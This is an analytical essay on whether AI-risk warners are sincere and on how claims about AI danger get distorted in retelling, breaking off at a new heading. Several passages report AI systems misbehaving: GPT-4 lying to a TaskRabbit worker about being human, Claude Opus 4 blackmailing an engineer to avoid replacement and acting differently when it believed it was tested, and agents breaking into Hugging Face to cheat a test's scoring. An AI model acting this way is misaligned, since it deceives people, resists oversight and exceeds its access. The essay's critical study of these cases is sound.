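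Being willing to forecast costs little, and a bullshitter who forgets his predictions may make more of them than anyone.

### Separating self-deception from warranted belief

An observation helps to tell two states apart only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Asking a speaker whether she believes what she says and has good reasons for it therefore doesn't help, because informed, self-deceived, credulous and lying speakers will all say yes.

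A motive also doesn't distinguish informed speakers from self-deceived ones, because both gain the same rewards. If nine in ten speakers of each kind have such a motive, finding one doesn't change the odds that a speaker is self-deceived rather than informed. Burry's argument gives a listener a reason to examine the companies' warnings, but she still has to examine them before dismissing them. If a motive were enough to dismiss a claim, an executive could dismiss any critic who sells a newsletter.

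A better test is whether the speaker checks claims on both sides equally carefully. An observer can go through what a campaigner has shared over a year and count how often she traced a claim to its source. If she did so for nine of ten reassuring claims and two of ten alarming ones, she was applying different standards, unless the reassuring claims were much more surprising. A colleague can run a cleaner version of the test by hiding a survey's results and asking her whether she would trust its methods.

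Evidence that the engineer checked both sides alike can break the tie between self-deception and warranted belief. After her sacrifice, the odds on lying, self-deception and warranted belief were 1 to 20 to 20. Suppose her notes show equal checking, and that this is three times as likely if her belief is warranted as it is under either of the other two states. The odds become 1 to 20 to 60, which puts warranted belief at 74 per cent, self-deception at 25 per cent and lying at about 1 per cent. The factor of three is again invented, and it would be lower if she knew that someone would read her notes.

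Scoring a speaker's forecasts tests whether her confidence is justified, but it takes more than a few. Suppose she gives ten separate events an 80 per cent chance each and only six happen. Even if 80 per cent was the right probability, a result that poor would occur by luck about 12 per cent of the time. If she makes 50 such forecasts and only 30 come true, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecaster swayed by her motives will tend to err on the same side, while an honest one should sometimes overrate the danger and sometimes underrate it.

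A change of mind tells us most when it goes against the speaker's interests. The engineer who gave up her shares lost money acting on a belief she already held. If she later reads a strong criticism, lowers her estimate from ten per cent to four and loses donors and friends over it, she has shown that evidence can change her mind even when she would rather it didn't. An executive shows the same if he has promised that a product is safe and then delays it because of a bad test result. But people who change sides can find new admirers, so the listener has to ask whether the speaker lost anything by changing. A speaker who has never changed her mind may have seen no good reason to, so her consistency counts against her only if the evidence has changed.

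## Do people who warn about AI believe what they say?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Explaining his decision on X, he wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Over the next few weeks, several sceptics repeated their long-held suspicion that AI companies play up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

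### Warnings as advertising

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that the warnings appeal to investors because a machine that might end the human race seems worth an enormous investment. Michael Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), makes the same point about customers, who would assume that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can answer their work emails.

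Neither Seymour nor Serazio accuses Coxon of lying. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon speaks in good faith, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Both describe what the warnings do for the companies, and they could be right even if every speaker had excellent evidence, just as a doctor's honest warning about a bad flu season also helps to sell vaccines.

The case for deliberate hype rests more on timing. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* notes that Anthropic was planning to go public in the autumn, at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, and that AI leaders commonly raise huge sums soon after an ominous warning. The timing is weak evidence, because companies that are always raising money will raise some soon after almost anything they say.

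It is also doubtful that frightening people is good for business. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings could lead politicians to halt data centre construction when the companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations. If the warnings are marketing, he writes, they are "a massive failure". The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

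Suppose that sounding dangerous adds 1 per cent, or $20 billion, to the value of a $2 trillion company, and that a government pause would halve that value, a loss of $1 trillion. The warning then pays only if it raises the chance of a pause by less than 2 percentage points. These figures are invented, and an executive might expect a smaller increase than that, or hope for rules that hurt smaller rivals more. But a warning is a risky way to advertise when a company can impress investors by publishing test results.

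Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The ads offer help with book clubs and children's letters. The companies apparently don't think fear sells subscriptions, though investors may respond to it differently.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls every version of the claim that AI warnings are marketing "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. Alexander isn't neutral, since he has warned about AI for years and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. His reasons still deserve checking one at a time, because they apply to some speakers much better than to others.

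### What each speaker stands to gain and lose

"People who warn about AI" includes people with opposite incentives:

| Who gives the warning | What alarm may bring | What alarm may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Products that look powerful, a name for responsibility, rules that burden smaller rivals | Pauses, strict laws, frightened customers |
| Their staff | Respect from colleagues who share the fear, shares that rise if investors are impressed | Trouble with the employer, shares that fall if governments step in |
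| People who resigned | Interviews, book deals, jobs with campaign groups | Salary, shares not yet earned, a career in the industry |
| Paid campaigners | Donations, and with them a salary | Better-paid work elsewhere, ridicule if nothing happens |
| Academics with no tie to a company | Public attention, grants for safety research | Standing among sceptical colleagues |
| Politicians and journalists who pass the warning on | Votes and readers | Support and advertising from the industry |

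The marketing charge fits the top row best, and staff who own shares have a weaker version of the same motive. It doesn't fit an academic who owns no shares. People who have resigned may want their old employer to do badly. Kantrowitz says they have a different incentive, since there is "a good career to be made" in speaking out against AI companies, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings.

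### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Anthropic employees don't own their shares until they vest, which takes six months. Coxon told Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four. Alexander guesses that leaving early cost him millions of dollars. The date matters more than the exact sum, because someone staging a resignation for fame could have waited two more months and received the shares too. Mills notes that researchers who quit Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably already received their shares.

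Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if investors came to believe AI was all-powerful. But he has said that the world may need a temporary ban on improving AI models, and a ban would be unlikely to help OpenAI's share price.

He has also admitted things that weaken his story. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about the future. He told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone who cared only about the effect of his words would have had little reason to say either thing, although a skilled persuader may concede small points to seem fair.

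Coxon does less well on forecasts with dates. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He gave a date, the end of 2027, but because he said "could", he will not have been wrong if nothing happens by then.

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

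Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, and Stanciuc describes it as unprompted. If Seymour is right, Hubinger risked little by making it. But admitting that there is no plan is a strange way to promote a company that markets itself as careful. A suspicious reader could point to a further remark in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, that the risk from present models is low. This suits the company because it presents the current product as safe and the next one as extremely powerful. But an honest researcher who believed the risk was low would also say so, and Coxon, who no longer works at the company, also says it is low.

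Comparing what people say in public with what they say in private would provide another kind of evidence. Coxon claims that executives tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". If so, they are playing down the danger in public rather than hyping it, but this is one man's account of people he doesn't name.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Alexander values the shares Kokotajlo could have lost at $2 million. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not take back shares former staff had earned. How much Kokotajlo eventually kept matters little for judging his sincerity, because he had reason to think refusing would be expensive when he did it.

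The refusal is good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. It is less direct evidence that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 80 per cent, the figure Alexander gives for him, because a man who put it at 5 per cent, or who was angry with his employer, might also have refused to sign. His later career fits the high figure better. He started a non-profit to warn about AI, although someone with his experience could have earned far more by building it. He has also gained a good deal of status, including a place on *Time*'s 2024 list of influential people in AI, but very few people could have counted on that when they gave up the money.

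Public resignations are also a selective sample. A researcher who leaves in fear of human extinction makes the news, while one who decides the fears are exaggerated and stays does not. A reader who counts only resignations will overestimate how many insiders are alarmed, even if everyone who resigned was sincere.

### Before there was anything to sell

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has the strongest financial motive of the people discussed so far, but he was talking about the danger long before the company was founded in 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, published a record of a strategy meeting it held on 27 October 2013 (MIRI 2014). The participants included Amodei, who was listed as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

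The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, begins with Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explaining that he, Amodei and a third visitor often complained to each other about MIRI's "bad strategy". So Amodei was taking the subject seriously while disagreeing with the most alarmed people in the field. His presence doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

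By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. Alexander quotes an interview from that July in which Amodei described a safety team of two, himself and Paul Christiano, and said he hoped competing organisations would cooperate as AI became more powerful. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that he gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how they could raise more money. This is one person's memory of a private meeting years earlier, but in it the warning competed with fundraising for attention.

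Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, leaves no doubt that the people he met who feared AI were sincere. His account is useful because he doesn't share their fear. Just over ten years ago, when AI had little presence in most people's lives, he spent months in San Francisco, London and Oxford listening to people who thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless they could put safeguards in place. He didn't believe them, and he still sees something close to madness in their rationalism.

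These dates also count against the theory in Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". That would be blowback, but Amodei was worried years before the company existed. Ball also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford and not for a technology company, was warning of AI in 2014.

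### The belief that suits the builders

Ball may be closer to the truth about a second belief that often accompanies the first, that careless people will build AI if careful people don't. Seymour asks why people would go on building something they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. They answer with this second belief, and so, he writes, "the risk is the justification".

Hardly anyone wants AI to be deadly, but an engineer who loves the work or an executive with a company to run has strong reason to want to believe that they should be the ones to build it. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. He told Mills that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps justify pressing ahead.

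The argument may still be sound, since stopping alone might achieve little if a less careful rival really would reach the same point a few months later. But a motive would have the most influence on the step from "this is dangerous" to "so we must do it first". Someone can have good reason to believe AI is dangerous and still have a motivated belief about who should be trusted with it. An outsider can test that step by asking what evidence would persuade the company that a rival was also willing to stop, and whether anyone there looks for such evidence as hard as they look for signs of a race.

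Plain lying is therefore a poor explanation for many of these warnings. It doesn't fit Coxon, who left before his shares vested, or Kokotajlo. It is hard to reconcile with Amodei's record, though a long-held belief doesn't guarantee that every statement he makes as a chief executive is honest. But Coxon's case is no evidence either way about the sincerity of someone who joined the industry last year and has given up nothing.

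### Hired because they were worried

Sincere people can still be badly mistaken, and several influences would produce sincere alarm whatever the evidence. One is self-selection. Suppose half of all qualified researchers are seriously worried about AI, and the worried ones are four times as likely to join a company known for caution. Then 80 per cent of the people who join will be worried, and employees will find that most of their colleagues agree about the danger even if working there has changed nobody's mind.

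Once there, they hear each other's views. Coxon told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the "endgame" and of "crunch time" for humanity, phrases he picked up there. A newcomer could mistake these shared views for hundreds of independent judgments. The 2013 meeting has a similar weakness as evidence. MIRI describes its three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei's interest predates his company but not his friendships in that community.

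Paid campaigners' salaries depend on the danger, while company staff's salaries depend on ignoring it or claiming to manage it. Both groups also spend years arguing one side, which tends to shift their beliefs towards it. Loyalty is harder to measure than money and may matter more. A person whose friends, partner and reputation are all tied to one camp would lose most of them by changing her mind, which is worse than losing a bonus.

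Academics with no company ties are the best check on these influences, and Alexander emphasizes surveys in which many researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who invented modern AI methods, and says that neither had ties to a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. But neither man needed the fame, and both were conceding that their life's work might be a disaster, which people don't usually want to believe.

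### Do worried experts know more?

If the belief is justified, people who have studied the arguments should be more inclined to hold it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some evidence that they are. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the risks were exaggerated and expected to be able to switch off a system that behaved badly. The other saw future AI as an agent with drives of its own.

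The least worried people knew least about the arguments for worry. Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 per cent, which doesn't fit that figure and seems to be a mistake.) People who reject a danger without knowing the main argument for it are in a weak position. Still, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so mild concern was common even among people who had read little.

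Knowledge and worry can go together for other reasons. People who already fear AI read more about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of the job. The worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group knew more than the other about its own subject.

Field counts only ten safety researchers among the respondents, most of whom came through a Cambridge fellowship in that field with which he was affiliated. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57, 1.86, 4.29 and so on), which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about their beliefs. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics. A gap that large is probably real, but answers from seven people in much the same circle can't show whether reading the arguments produced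 it.

### Money on both sides of an argument

The best case that the alarm is motivated comes from opponents who have a motive of their own. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company they hope will one day automate all valuable work. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three had expected the book to be full of evidence for its title, and complain that it isn't. They argue that its theory makes no predictions that could fail before the final disaster, so believers can fit any observation into it.

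If the theory that AI will kill us can absorb every event, a person who believes it can't discover that she is wrong, and she will look much like a self-deceiver who explains away each piece of bad news. Defenders of the theory answer that if "AI will kill us" and "AI will be fine" predict the same events up to the crisis, neither can be refuted before then. That answer is fair against anyone who is certain of safety, but it works less well against someone who says only that extraordinary claims need evidence.

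The theory does make some earlier predictions, though loose ones. Coxon told Mills that models which know when someone is testing them were once science fiction and are now "just a daily fact". The worried side had expected this, which counts in their favour, though how much is disputed. The same is true of the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's systems broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. People who fear AI saw this as a first sign of machines escaping control. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's opposite view, that engineers had given the systems tools and relaxed the restrictions, so the programs did what people had set them up to do.

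The online argument over the Mechanize article was largely about money. One reader found the founders' arguments reasonable but could not read them in good faith, because their business depended on speeding up AI. Others replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would lose its donations if he said the danger was small. His defenders answered that he could earn as much elsewhere, while the founders of a successful automation company could become billionaires.

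Both sides then pointed to their own pasts. One of the founders said that he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him money partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had changed MIRI's direction twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told his main backer, who was funding a rush to build advanced AI, that its safety might be a problem. If he remembers this correctly, he changed his mind against his own interest. Another reader pointed out that motivated reasoning often protects a person's self-image, and that people will give up a lot to keep that image, so neither history rules out motivated reasoning.

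If Amodei's views in 2013 clear him of inventing the danger for profit, then by the same reasoning the founder's earlier posts clear him of inventing his scepticism for profit. The founder thinks that people's social circles affect their opinions on AI far more than money does.

### People who say there is nothing to fear

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun was already dismissing such fears when he worked for Meta, so he held this opinion before he ran his present company, though not before he worked in the industry.

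Personal sacrifices are harder to find among people who say AI is safe. The counterpart to Coxon would be a campaigner who resigned, giving up salary and friends, because she had concluded that the danger was small. Such people may exist, but news of their resignations would be unlikely to reach 100 million readers. An executive who says AI is safe while selling it gives up nothing by saying so, which makes his words weaker evidence of what he believes than Coxon's are.

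Field's results are weak evidence that working in industry makes people less worried about AI. On average, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), and more of them wanted human-level AI as soon as possible (36 per cent against 23). Only 18 respondents worked in industry, so chance could explain both gaps. Self-selection could also explain them.

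Sceptical writers have something to gain as well. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer complains that the most sober publications treat the prospect of doom credulously, and says that an ambitious young journalist could make a career out of doubting it. He finds that most of the good sceptics write alone, on blogs and newsletters. Readers pay these writers for their scepticism, just as donors pay campaign groups to warn about AI.

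For politicians and journalists, whether they checked a claim is a better test than whether they sacrificed anything for it, because they seldom give up much either way. Sanders wrote that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future. He at least said whose opinion it was, and Hubinger is better placed to judge than a senator. But Sanders already wanted to regulate AI, so the announcement suited him, and we can't tell from his post whether he looked at the reasons behind it. Ball thinks the press hardly looked at the reasons and assumed that people who make a technology must know best. Reporters who dismiss every warning as marketing haven't checked the reasons either.

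Before giving his opinion, O'Connell tells readers that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars, his share of a settlement with authors over the use of their books. A disclosure like this would help readers judge any of these speakers.

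## What happens to alarming AI claims as they are repeated

Most people hear about the dangers of AI from reporters, politicians or friends, who usually heard about them from somebody else. Comparing a claim's original wording with later versions shows what people left out when they repeated it. The best-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

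### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at one of two large machine learning conferences the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17 per cent. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways:

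- Respondents divided 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for it, which has half the answers on either side, was 5 per cent. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent, and 25 per cent gave it zero.
- Some respondents gave the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 149 answers had a median of 5 per cent.
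- Others gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same thing. The 162 answers had a median of 10 per cent.

Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way that could happen. AI Impacts notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance, or respondents may have found a specific story more likely than a general one. Anyone who wanted a figure to quote could choose between 5 and 10 per cent on the same page. They could also have quoted a more hopeful result, that respondents on average gave good outcomes 50 per cent and bad ones 31.

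### Half the engineers

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. One slide claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because we couldn't control AI. It included the cause but left out disempowerment, in which people could survive but permanently lose power over their future.

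Later that month the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the *New York Times*, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 per cent chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They wrote that a survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them put the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 per cent or more. This time the claim included disempowerment but left out the cause.

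AI Impacts invited people because they had published at a conference, whether or not they had any connection to a leading company. The figure of 700 covers everyone who replied, but only 162 people answered the loss-of-control question, the only one with both the essay's wording and a median of 10 per cent. The sentence leaves out loss of control as the cause, so it reads like a result for the general question, on which half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more. The aeroplane comparison also suggests that the respondents had built what they were judging, when they were guessing about machines that nobody had built yet.

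But Harari and his co-authors did not invent the figure. It would have been accurate, and still alarming, to write that nearly half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The technology magazine Stuff (2023) repeated the claim in April. It described the respondents as "700 AI academics and researchers", which was more accurate than the essay's description, and kept the words about disempowerment. Later that month, in her newsletter, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the claim to the 162 answers. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa instead objected to the experts, arguing in a thread about the essay that they benefit from making AI look powerful and could "easily deceive themselves into believing it". Even if he is right about their motives, that isn't evidence of what the respondents answered.

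Some critics wrongly concluded that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents so they could ask more questions. In the 2023 survey, 96 per cent of the people who saw a typical question answered it. If 162 randomly chosen respondents split evenly, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The people who never replied to the survey are a more serious problem.

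### Reporting a five per cent median

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023, inviting about 20,000 people from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about an event at Harvard, reports that 1,321 people answered the general extinction question, with a median answer of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent.

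When the survey results came out in January 2024, Gizmodo's headline, "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction", made a wide spread of answers sound like an agreed forecast. IFLScience mistakenly called the 5 per cent figure the mean, which made the result less alarming, because the real mean was more than three times as high.

AI Impacts also made a mistake in a post that DailyAI reproduced, writing that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%" instead of "at least 10%". The difference matters because people like round numbers, and many may have answered exactly 10%. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts had to explain that a 5% median doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of both the survey and the headlines, including from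 a participant who regretted taking part.

### What the newest survey supports

AI Impacts questioned researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes the method and the main results. The three surveys compare like this:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 4,271 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
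| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general extinction question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Average, general extinction question | Not given | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 48% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51% (three extinction questions combined) |

The evidence for the famous claim is therefore better now than when Harari and his co-authors made it. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained, and 1,489 of them answered one of the three extinction questions. About half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. But nobody asked them about extinction alone, so we don't know how much of the risk they had in mind was extinction.

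The median answer rose from 5 to 10 per cent, while the average rose by about an eighth. If many people answer exactly 5 or exactly 10, the median can jump from one to the other when only a few change their answers, so it would be misleading to say that researchers' fears had doubled.

Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than others, the survey overstates how common worry is. Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, worked through this problem in a discussion of the 2023 results. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, he pointed out that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share giving at least 10 per cent might be about 20 per cent instead of 40. In general, if a share q of respondents are worried, and worried people are k times as likely to reply, the true share is

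q / (q + k(1 − q))

For the 51 per cent in the latest survey, this gives:

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| Twice | 34% |
| Three times | 26% |

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and the payment to respondents should attract people who don't care about the subject. In 2023, those who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. These are good reasons, but they come from the people who ran the survey, and the response rate has since fallen.

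A self-selected audience can give very different answers. Attendees at the Harvard event about AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the general question beforehand, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2024 survey put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People whose answers depend this much on phrasing probably don't have a precise estimate of the risk of extinction either.

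Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The respondents were also split on pace, as 34 per cent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster and 34 per cent if it developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have moved, but the two results can't show by how much, because being most optimistic about a slower pace isn't the same as favouring a slowdown.

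Some writers repeated the 2024 result carefully. Alexander quotes the full phrase about disempowerment and explains how AI Impacts chose its respondents, but leaves out the response rate. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, gives the wording, the number who answered and the response rate in three sentences.

### Ten per cent of what?

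Several other warnings use the same round number, and people who remember only the number can easily mix them up:

| Source | Probability | Event | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the 2024 survey | 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| More than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10% | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards |

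NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes the MIT estimate alongside warnings of extinction, but includes the estimate's definition. A reader who remembers only "experts say 10 per cent" can't tell whether the figure refers to the end of humanity or to a financial loss that one very destructive hurricane can cause.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes the claim between its text and its summary. The text correctly reports that Hubinger gave his figure for "the next decade". The summary attributes it to "researchers" and applies it to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points fall before the end of 2030.

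By contrast, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) keeps such conditions. It reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no date. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

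OpenAI described a test by the non-profit Alignment Research Center in the system card, or safety report, that it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The center had GPT-4 message a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had told it to reason out loud, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

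Headlines soon said GPT-4 had hired a TaskRabbit worker by itself. In June 2023 Mitchell examined the testers' fuller account in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* She found that a human had suggested TaskRabbit and that GPT-4, which couldn't browse the web, had relied on a human to carry out its instructions. Many retellings also left out OpenAI's statement that the GPT-4 versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help.

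GPT-4 did lie to the worker, and it made up the excuse itself, but the human helpers' role undermines the impression that it planned and carried out the scheme alone. Yet in Harari's book *Nexus*, published more than a year after Mitchell's article, GPT-4 still goes to the site and contacts the worker itself. Harari may never have seen the correction, which appeared in a newsletter.

### The drone that killed nobody

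In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary included his account of a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade it to attack. In his account, the drone therefore killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

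Newspapers worldwide reported the story in early June, and the word "simulated" came late in some headlines. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The society added his correction to its page and many outlets reported it, so it spread much more widely than Mitchell's. But anyone who saw only the first headlines would still think the test had happened.

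### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The researchers gave the model emails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

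The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the company was fictional, but people often share headlines without reading further. To readers who don't know the company was fictional, 84 per cent sounds like the chance that an AI system will blackmail whoever tries to switch it off.

It would also be careless to dismiss the result because the setting was artificial. The next month Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models from several other companies resorted to blackmail in similar tests. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 per cent of cases when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A fair summary would be that leading AI models often chose blackmail in a fictional test that left them almost no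 alternative.

### A warning that events bore out

Safety researchers have long warned that an AI system given a score to maximise may earn it in a way its designers never intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote, calls this "reward hacking". Some people went further and predicted that capable systems would break out of their test environments to achieve their goals.

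In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how a test would score them so that they could outwit it. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predict an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

The breach confirmed the warning about tests and scores. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, which would also require AI systems that people couldn't stop. People who had repeated the warning without checking it were right, but that didn't make them better informed.

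Reports of the breach lost detail too. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the agents had hacked "a rival company to solve a problem". Hugging Face isn't much of a rival to OpenAI, and the article gives no hint that the "problem" was how to cheat on a test.

### "AI has hit a wall"

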